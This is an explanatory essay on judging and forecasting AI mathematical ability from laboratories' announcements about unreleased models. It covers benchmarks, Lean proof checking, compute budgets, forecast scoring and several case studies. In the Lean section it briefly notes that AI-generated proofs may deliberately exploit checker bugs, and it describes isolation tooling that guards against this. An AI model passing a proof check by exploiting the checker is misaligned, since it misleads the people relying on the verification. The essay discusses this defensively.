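# Forecasting AI capabilities from unreleased models: the evidence from mathematics

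## Unreleased models, mathematical tests and forecasts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on hundreds of previously unsolved problems in mathematics. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal model that the public could not use at the time.

An unreleased model is one that a laboratory has trained and uses internally but that the public cannot access, and an announcement is the laboratory's public statement of a result from such a model. A forecaster who uses announcements to judge how capable AI is, and how fast it is improving, can read the results but, as an outsider, cannot run the model, examine most of its failures, or tell whether ordinary users will have the same ability next month or in two years. Mathematicians have also complained about the form announcements take. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that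 proper evaluation suffers when results arrive through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper. OpenAI's October release was better in this respect. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers in it, though only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of developing a model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model very large amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the raw model for use. An important method for mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and is rewarded for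 correct answers. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They can then deploy it internally, for their own staff, or externally, for customers and the public.

A laboratory can use the model before this process ends. It saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from partway through training, and staff can run a checkpoint much as they would run the final model.

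Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the later stages. According to its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's abilities and safety tests, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. When Anthropic published the card on 7 April, it gave access only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence, rather than releasing the model generally. It released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes that model's safeguards, which hand queries on some topics to a weaker model.

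The release lag is the time between the announcement of a model and public access to one equally capable. If the April card counts as the announcement, the lag was nine weeks. By the time the public had access, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for fifteen weeks. Access can also differ between models of the same ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Fable has safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass verification.

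Because the stages overlap, a laboratory can have several unreleased models at once. One may have finished training and be waiting for safety tests or safeguards, as Mythos Preview was in the spring, while the next training run is already producing usable checkpoints. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted a set of research problems called First Proof, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the team had mostly used "one of the models we're currently training", The Sociable reported. Research groups also build prototypes to test an idea, without a product planned. Outsiders find these harder to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "unreleased, experimental", and Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits a result from August to an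 "unreleased research version of Claude". Neither description makes clear whether the company ever meant to release the model.

Forecasts of when the public will get an unreleased model's capabilities depend on the model's stage of development. A finished model may be released within weeks. A half-trained one will probably take longer, and may be better by the time it comes out. A prototype may never be released, and the public would then have to wait until somebody builds its methods into another model. In October, OpenAI said it was working to release the model behind its results.

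### Three kinds of mathematical test

The simplest test uses questions with a known final answer, usually a number, and a program compares the model's answer with the key. Such questions mostly come in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule that let people compare models. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe a hard benchmark of unpublished problems with answers so large or complicated that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

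The answer key can contain more errors than its makers think. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated at launch that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, now gives an error rate of 43% for the main tiers of that first version and 40% for the hardest tier. At those rates, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 57% on the main tiers. Scores can also be too high if the questions leaked into a model's training data, because the test then partly measures memory. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model's argument was correct, since the model may work out a few small cases, spot the pattern and never prove it.

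Other tests require a proof, a complete argument, which people grade. The Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, works this way. Research proofs are much harder to grade. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. First Proof shows how a grade can change as review continues. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems, which leading experts had set, and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Pachocki at one point thought that at least six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. After more feedback on the same attempts, the company's figure was at least five, and experts had judged one it had been confident about to be wrong, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Researchers had also sometimes prompted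 the model to refine or clarify its reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the model alone.

Open problems have no answer key, so experts have to read the proof or a computer has to check it. On a specialised question, only a handful of people may be able to judge. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. A problem that looks open may also have been solved already, in an old paper that nobody had connected with it.

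A laboratory may report how many problems its model solved but leave out how many it attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate. In October, OpenAI disclosed that 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. Without the second number, the 372 results would have been equally consistent with a model that solves nearly every problem it tries.

### What a Lean check guarantees

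Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it uses. Axioms are statements assumed without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones that are harmless, and anyone can use Lean to print the axioms a theorem depends on. If the author left a gap to fill in later, it appears in the printed list as an extra axiom.

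A successful computer check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions, however long the proof is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. People can trust the conclusion without reading those lines.

Some precautions are still sensible. The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, along with code that deliberately exploits bugs. It recommends that users guard against malicious attempts by writing the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the statement in that file.

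People have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, because no checker can confirm it. A recent case shows how small a slip could be. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof, from an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved transformations, on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles. The question is whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not.

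Omitting the word "closed" from the statement would make the question much easier and reverse its answer. If an operator is applied repeatedly to any nonzero vector, the finite combinations of the resulting vectors always form a subspace of the kind the question would then require. Replacing "Hilbert space" with "Banach space", a broader class, would make the theorem only repeat what Per Enflo and Charles Read proved in the 1980s. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checked for both errors and found neither. The auditors ran the proof through three separate checkers and traced each term of the statement back to Lean's standard mathematical library. They also deleted the condition "closed", and the proof failed, as it should.

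Somebody has to check that each theorem's formal statement matches the original problem. In the October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet done this check when Leech and colleagues wrote. It often takes far less work than reading the proof. For example, one of the papers is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines.

### Test-time compute

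Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The same model can work on a question for ten seconds or for days. Extra time lets it write out more intermediate steps, break the problem into parts and compare different approaches.

Extra compute also allows more attempts. If a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, in twenty tries and above 99% in a hundred. The model would therefore look much weaker on a test that allows one try than on a test that allows a hundred. This calculation somewhat overstates the gain, because tries by one model tend to fail in the same ways, and repetition doesn't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving. The gain also depends on having some way to identify a correct try,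 which Lean provides for proofs.

The amount of computation behind OpenAI's announced results varies widely. The average result in October took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's expensive tier, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. A month earlier, apparently with the same internal model, the company had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the solution. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that roughly 10,000 agents, copies of the model that work largely on their own, ran in parallel. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's figure of about 88 hours from launch to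 solution. If every agent ran the whole time, the total was about 880,000 agent-hours, spread over several famous problems. An agent-hour and an hour of ChatGPT Pro may not be the same amount of computation, but the September effort was far larger on any conversion. Once the model is public, many users could pay for an effort like October's, but very few could pay for one like September's. A new result may therefore reflect a better model or just a bigger budget, and a forecaster who does not know the budget cannot easily tell which.

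### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared directly, and old benchmarks become too easy to tell new models apart. Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale. It fits a statistical model to scores on 59 benchmarks, giving each of 264 AI models a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty. Epoch AI first corrects the scores for lucky guesses and known errors, so a raw 40% on the main tiers of the first FrontierMath, where only 57% was attainable, counts as about 70%. The index uses a model's highest score across levels of thinking effort, so it describes models near their best. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Only the differences between models' points are meaningful. Separate versions of the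 index for mathematics and software can rank models differently. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software by 164 to 167. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a rating, so solving a single problem, even a famous one, is not enough to place an unreleased model on the scale.

### How forecasts are stated and scored

A forecast can give a probability, such as a 70% chance that something happens by the end of next year, or a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Both need a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what counts, by when, and who decides. For example, the claim that AI will solve the invariant subspace problem by the end of 2026 might resolve on the day Anthropic published, once outsiders had rerun the Lean proof, or only when a journal accepts the paper. Journal review was still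 pending when Go Check Yourself finished its audit. If the forecaster wanted to predict what the public can do with AI, none of those events would settle the question.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that OpenAI will release its October model by a certain date, and another gives 90%. If OpenAI does, the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second 0.01. If it does not, the first scores 0.7² = 0.49 and the second 0.81. The second forecaster may well do better on this one question. But if each gives the same probability every time on ten such questions, and seven come true, the first averages 0.21 and the second 0.25, which is also the score for answering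 50% every time.

A single outcome is less useful for judging a median date, because a sensible forecaster expects half of all events to happen before their median dates. But if nearly all the events in a large set happen early, the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

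## Exam results announced before release

An announcement about an unreleased model is easier to check when the answers to the problems are already known. Outsiders can regrade the same proofs, or repeat the test once the model is public. They have done one of these for three well-known announcements: OpenAI's FrontierMath score in December 2024, the gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI's attempt at the first round of First Proof in February 2026.

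### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3, then its newest reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 in a livestream titled "Early evals for OpenAI o3". At the time, only researchers who applied to help with safety testing could get access. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) recorded chief executive Sam Altman's plan to launch a small version around the end of January and the full model shortly afterwards. OpenAI released the full model to the public on 16 April 2025.

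Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the company could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. The next-best model had solved about 2%. Automatic marking left little room for dispute about which answers were correct, but OpenAI had run the test itself, and Chen didn't specify how much computation "aggressive" meant or which version of the problem set the company had used.

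Viewers also didn't hear who had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising when it published the clarification. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. By late January Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't mean that it trained on them, but outsiders couldn't rule it out.

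Epoch AI tested the public o3 as soon as it could and published a score of about 10% on 18 April, two days after the release (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Epoch AI offered several possible explanations for the difference between its result and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, the software around a model that prompts it and runs its code. It might also have used different problems. Epoch AI's retest covered 290 problems from a February 2025 version of the benchmark, while OpenAI's figure may have come from 180 problems in a November 2024 version.

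The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if the newer set included all 180 older problems, and all 29 correct answers were among them, the public model would have scored 16% on the older set, well short of 25%. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because a gap of 15 percentage points is about four standard errors with samples of this size, if the two sets were equally hard. The faulty answer keys that Epoch AI later found would have lowered both scores.

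The remaining gap could come from differences in the model or in the computation, and there is evidence for both. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test made of visual puzzles, had verified scores of 75.7% and 87.5% for the December preview at two levels of compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation later found the released o3 significantly weaker and suggested that changes in architecture and training data might be responsible. As for computation, Chen had said in December that the high score needed unusual settings. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gap came from each.

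The December claim may well have been true of the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor forecast of what customers would get, even though the product had the same name. A forecaster who measured the release lag from December to April would get about four months, yet the model released in April did not have the announced ability, at least in the form Epoch AI tested.

Even an accurate score would have been hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay written when o3-mini was new, points out that some FrontierMath problems turned out to need much less insight than their authors expected. If a later model jumped from 30% to 60%, readers who couldn't see the problems wouldn't know whether it had become a far better mathematician or had only solved more of the easy ones. According to the essay, the only remedy was to wait for the release and try the model on a few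 problems.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Wei's description of the test. The model read the official problem statements, worked under the same time limits as the students without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists marked each proof independently and finalised a score only when they all agreed.

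The model gave no answer to problem 6. Wei told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that this was a sign of progress, since models often fail to detect when they lack an answer. Twenty-six of the 630 students scored higher than the model.

Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had earned the same score on the same five problems. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's own coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they used for students. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language and finished within the contest's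 time limit.

Google's answers were marked more independently than OpenAI's, but its model was prepared more specifically for the contest. Google had trained this version further on theorem-proving data, given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that OpenAI's model was not built for the Olympiad. The coordinators confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but did not validate its system or process. Readers had to trust each company's word that its model had kept to the time limit and received no outside help.

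Neither announcement disclosed how much computation the proofs took. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said only that the team had increased the model's working time from minutes to hours. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former Olympiad gold medallist, explained at the time that such details matter because a team of students that might not reliably win bronze under exam conditions could reliably win gold if its leader let them work together, submitted only their best solutions, or quietly withdrew when none was good enough. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand.

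The companies also disagreed about when they should have announced their results. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the Olympiad's board had originally asked all AI laboratories to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to a board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) quotes both. The companies may have heard different requests because Google was taking part officially and OpenAI was not. The dispute was mostly about courtesy to the students, but the timing also affected the evidence, since the first result the public heard about was one that the contest had not marked.

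OpenAI's marking nevertheless seems to have been sound. The company published its proofs, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), which examines both companies' solutions, says the five proofs contain no logical gaps.

The same article argues that the medals were weak evidence of how far AI had advanced, because the five solved problems were relatively easy. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team.

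| Problem | Chen's rating | Result for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Not solved |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Five of the problems on this exam were rated 25 or lower, and only one other exam since 2000 had at least that many. Problem 6 was one of only three since 2000 that Chen rated as "brutal", and six students got full marks on it. The exam therefore had no problems rated between 25 and 50, which could have separated a modest advance from a large one. AI had already solved harder problems than the five it solved here. Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest in May, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad.

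This is a good argument about the difficulty of problems that AI could solve, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the result. Epoch AI itself credits the models with a real gain in reliability. The best public model on the same exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved only problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others. The testers took the best of its four submissions, each selected from 32 candidate proofs, so it had up to 128 chances at each problem. No public model solved problem 1, which was the easiest for humans. The experimental models submitted one proof per problem and got five right. This difference in complete solutions is important in mathematics because a proof with a gap doesn't establish its conclusion.

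It is unclear how much of the gain came from better models. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles reported getting a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a scaffold and no further training. If so, a public model already had much of the ability, and the laboratories had found ways to bring it out.

Wei had said that OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and Hsu confirmed that the new methods were not in GPT-5. Google's subscribers had only a "lightweight version" of Deep Think by mid-September, according to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025).

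### The first round of First Proof

*First Proof* used research problems instead of exam questions. Eleven mathematicians supplied ten questions from their own unpublished work, most of them lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) say in *First Proof* that each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that the organisers had never posted online. The organisers published the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could attempt the questions. They did not consider it a benchmark yet, because ten questions were too few and they had no formal grading scheme.

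Keeping the answers secret was difficult. After the deadline, the organisers found that a nearly identical proof of problem 9 already existed, and that an archived copy of one organiser's website still contained a sketch for problem 1. When the organisers tested the best public models before the launch, the models solved only problems 9 and 10.

OpenAI posted its ten attempts on 14 February and at first counted six as likely successes. Within a week, it dropped problem 2 from that count after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, leaving problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

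The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas. OpenAI supervised the model only lightly, by its own description, but its account lists several ways in which people took part:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After experts had commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them.
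- Staff passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts.

The company called the work "a fast sprint" and acknowledged that a controlled evaluation would have been cleaner. These admissions were unusually frank for an announcement, but readers can't use them to correct the score.

Some of the help was probably harmless. Asking the model to explain a correct step more fully adds no mathematics. But an expert's question can also reveal where a proof is weak, and the model may then repair an error it would have missed. Suggestions about strategy are more serious, because choosing an approach is often the hard part of a research problem, and a model told which of its earlier ideas to retry doesn't have to judge that for itself. Choosing the best attempt by hand also adds human judgement,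 although the people choosing could not always recognise a wrong proof, as the mistake over problem 2 shows.

According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers hadn't kept clear records of the conversations. A full record might have shown how much each kind of help contributed. OpenAI later added examples of its prompts and said it had found a way to get similar results without human help, but it had tried that method on only one of the proofs.

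Independent judgements of the final proofs appeared over the following months. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs and six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) treats OpenAI's proofs of problems 4 and 6 as settled by expert consensus and its proof of problem 2 as flawed.

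The most systematic check was less favourable. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, had at least three experts judge the proofs for each problem without knowing which system had written them. The experts unanimously accepted three of OpenAI's proofs, unanimously rejected three, and disagreed about four. Zhao and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were comparing OpenAI's model with their own system, which did better, but the blinding limits how much that interest could have affected the judgements.

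The blind review's three unanimous acceptances are compatible with OpenAI's revised count of five correct proofs, because an expert may fail to accept a correct proof. If each expert had an 85% chance of accepting a correct proof, independently of the others, all three would accept it only 61% of the time, and five correct proofs would produce about three unanimous acceptances. The review is also compatible with a true count of three or four, but it would be hard to reconcile with eight.

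#### Improvement during training

James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, tried the model on the problems over the weekend after they appeared. It solved problems 9 and 10, the two that public models could already solve. OpenAI judged that the model solved at least three more as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Lee described watching the model get "tangibly smarter day by day".

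If Lee was right, a few more days of training moved a model from matching the best public systems on this test to clearly beating them. An announcement about a model in training would then describe one checkpoint and could considerably understate the performance of a later checkpoint or the released version. The risk with o3 was instead that the public model would be weaker than the announced one.

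The evidence for improvement is weaker than it looks because the number of attempts was growing along with the training. If a model didn't improve at all and had a 10% chance of solving each of the eight remaining problems on any one attempt, it would still solve between two and three of them on average after four more attempts at each. Staff were also learning which strategies looked promising and passing some of that on. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have had to give every checkpoint the same ten problems, the same prompts and the same number of attempts. Lee saw the outputs first-hand and may well have been right that the model was improving, but the published results can't show how quickly.

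The same uncertainty affects comparisons with public models. Amateurs and professional mathematicians who built scaffolds around public models during the week added one problem to the two that the organisers had already seen solved. OpenAI and Google together solved about eight, at least in part. Better unreleased models could explain the difference, but so could better scaffolds or undisclosed human help, though Google denied using any. The organisers responded by running the systems themselves in the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the autonomy of the first round's systems as "not verified".

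*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had announced by name, passed seven of ten new problems with no human help during the run. The problems and the marking had changed, so this doesn't confirm the February score, but it does make it hard to argue that OpenAI's early results came only from human prompting.

### How well the early claims held up

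The laboratories' claims about particular proofs have held up fairly well. Both companies' Olympiad scores still stand. OpenAI's First Proof count fell from six to five within a week, and a strict reader might now put it at three or four. The o3 score on FrontierMath fell furthest, from 25% to about 10%, and was the only one of these results whose answers readers could not inspect. Most of the problems were private, so outsiders had to wait for a public model, which was not quite the same as the one OpenAI had tested.

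A forecaster should give more weight to an announcement that includes complete proofs than to one that gives only a percentage. Published proofs can show that a model, perhaps with help, reached a correct argument, but not how often it fails, what the attempt cost, or whether it would have succeeded alone. A forecaster needs to know these things to predict what a customer will be able to do, and the announcements gave the weakest evidence on them.

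How much to discount a claim also depends on what is being forecast. The announcements were close to conclusive evidence on whether any AI system could solve medium-difficulty Olympiad problems in July 2025. As a forecast of the next public model's score on FrontierMath, however, OpenAI's December figure was too high by a factor of two and a half. That factor comes from one model on one benchmark, so it should not be applied to every announcement. There are also only four results, three of them from OpenAI, and all were good enough for a company to want to publicise.

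Scores can still change around a launch, even when a laboratory is about to name the model and publish full results. Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and the published page later gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that changes between draft and final versions were normal, but figures for other companies' models also changed after publication. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m., and 83% the next day.

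## Open problems solved by unreleased models

A model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem, so a correct solution is better evidence of ability than an exam score. But the laboratory chooses which problems to try, how much to spend and which successes to publish. Between May and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to some of the best-known problems in mathematics, mostly from models that the public could not use. Few of the proofs have turned out to be wrong, but it is often much less clear how much the model did on its own and how often it failed on similar problems.

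### The unit distance problem

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the question in 1946. It is famous partly because it is easy to state, and Noga Alon of Princeton believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry has thought about it.

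Placing n points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair contains two points. Erdős found that a grid gives more pairs if the unit is a well-chosen longer distance between its points. In a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight possible steps. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives nearly 8n pairs when the grid is large. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in even more ways, and with the best choice the count grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The C/log log n term tends to zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n.

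Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Formally, the maximum would be at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works. The true rate is still unknown because the best upper limit, which dates from 1984, is higher, at roughly n^(4/3).

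The improvement has no practical effect. If C were 1, the extra term in the old exponent would fall below 0.014 only when n had more than 10^30 digits. The model had to find an argument, because a computer could not have discovered the improvement by trying arrangements of points.

Erdős's construction uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. How a whole number factorises in this system determines how many ways it can be written as a sum of two squares. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries produce many more differences of length one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well, but it was surprising to see them used on a question about distances in the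 plane.

OpenAI calls the model a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built a scaffold to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. Staff were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems when it produced the proof. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI published the proof with an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but the announcement doesn't give the cost, the size of the collection, or how many other problems the model solved.

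After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. A success rate is more useful to a forecaster than a single success because it shows how likely a customer would be to get the proof from one request. But OpenAI measured the rate on a problem it already knew a model could solve. The first problems a model solves tend to be those that suit it best, so its success rate on the rest of the collection was probably lower. Outsiders will also struggle to repeat the test on newer models, which may have been trained on the published proof.

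The result has been useful to mathematicians. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote the companion paper, asked whether the proof had taught them something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that built on the result, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues that disproved another conjecture.

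### A counterexample from a public model

In July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, which had been public since June, disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to calculate new coordinates for each point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original. A computer can easily verify an explicit counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place.

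The public had access to this ability for weeks before anyone used it to settle the conjecture. So when a laboratory announces a result from an unreleased model, a public model might have been able to do the same if somebody had tried.

### Ten results from an internal Astra

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. They cover a wide range of mathematics and theoretical computer science:

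- **Sphere packing:** a lower limit than before on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions.
- **Codes:** exponentially tighter limits on how many codewords a code can contain if any two must differ by a set amount.
- **Non-sofic groups:** a group, the kind of structure that describes symmetry, that simpler finite groups cannot approximate in a certain way.
- **Connes's rigidity conjecture:** a disproof of the claim that an associated object, the von Neumann algebra, always identifies which of certain groups it came from.
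- **Arithmetic circuits:** a proof that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, takes more operations than anyone had shown.
- **Quantum games:** a proof that two players' chance of winning every copy of a game falls exponentially with the number of copies, if they cannot always win one.
- **Closest vector problem:** a proof that even a rough approximation to the nearest point of a many-dimensional grid is hard to find, a question related to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.
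- **Ehrhart's conjecture:** the largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.
- **Ramsey numbers:** a proof that, as the number of colours grows, the number of points needed to force a single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially.
- **Extremal graph theory:** answers to two of Erdős's problems about how many links a network can have while avoiding given patterns.

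OpenAI says the model generated the mathematical arguments. Staff then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean files leave no step unproven. OpenAI also published the model's narration of how it reached each proof. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, considered this a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts. Without them, readers cannot tell whether staff suggested an approach.

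The main dispute was over how original the results were. OpenAI initially said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases that contradict this. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, which OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. Miller accused the company of misconduct. The main step in the proof about non-sofic groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but that the publicity was exaggerated.

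OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the announcement. The version Human Progress quotes says only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

The missing citations affect how difficult the problems look, but not the validity of the proofs, which Lean has checked. A problem on which every approach had failed for decades would be a harder test than one for which the main ideas had appeared recently. But the two papers behind the non-sofic result had been available for seven years, and no human had combined them in this way. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

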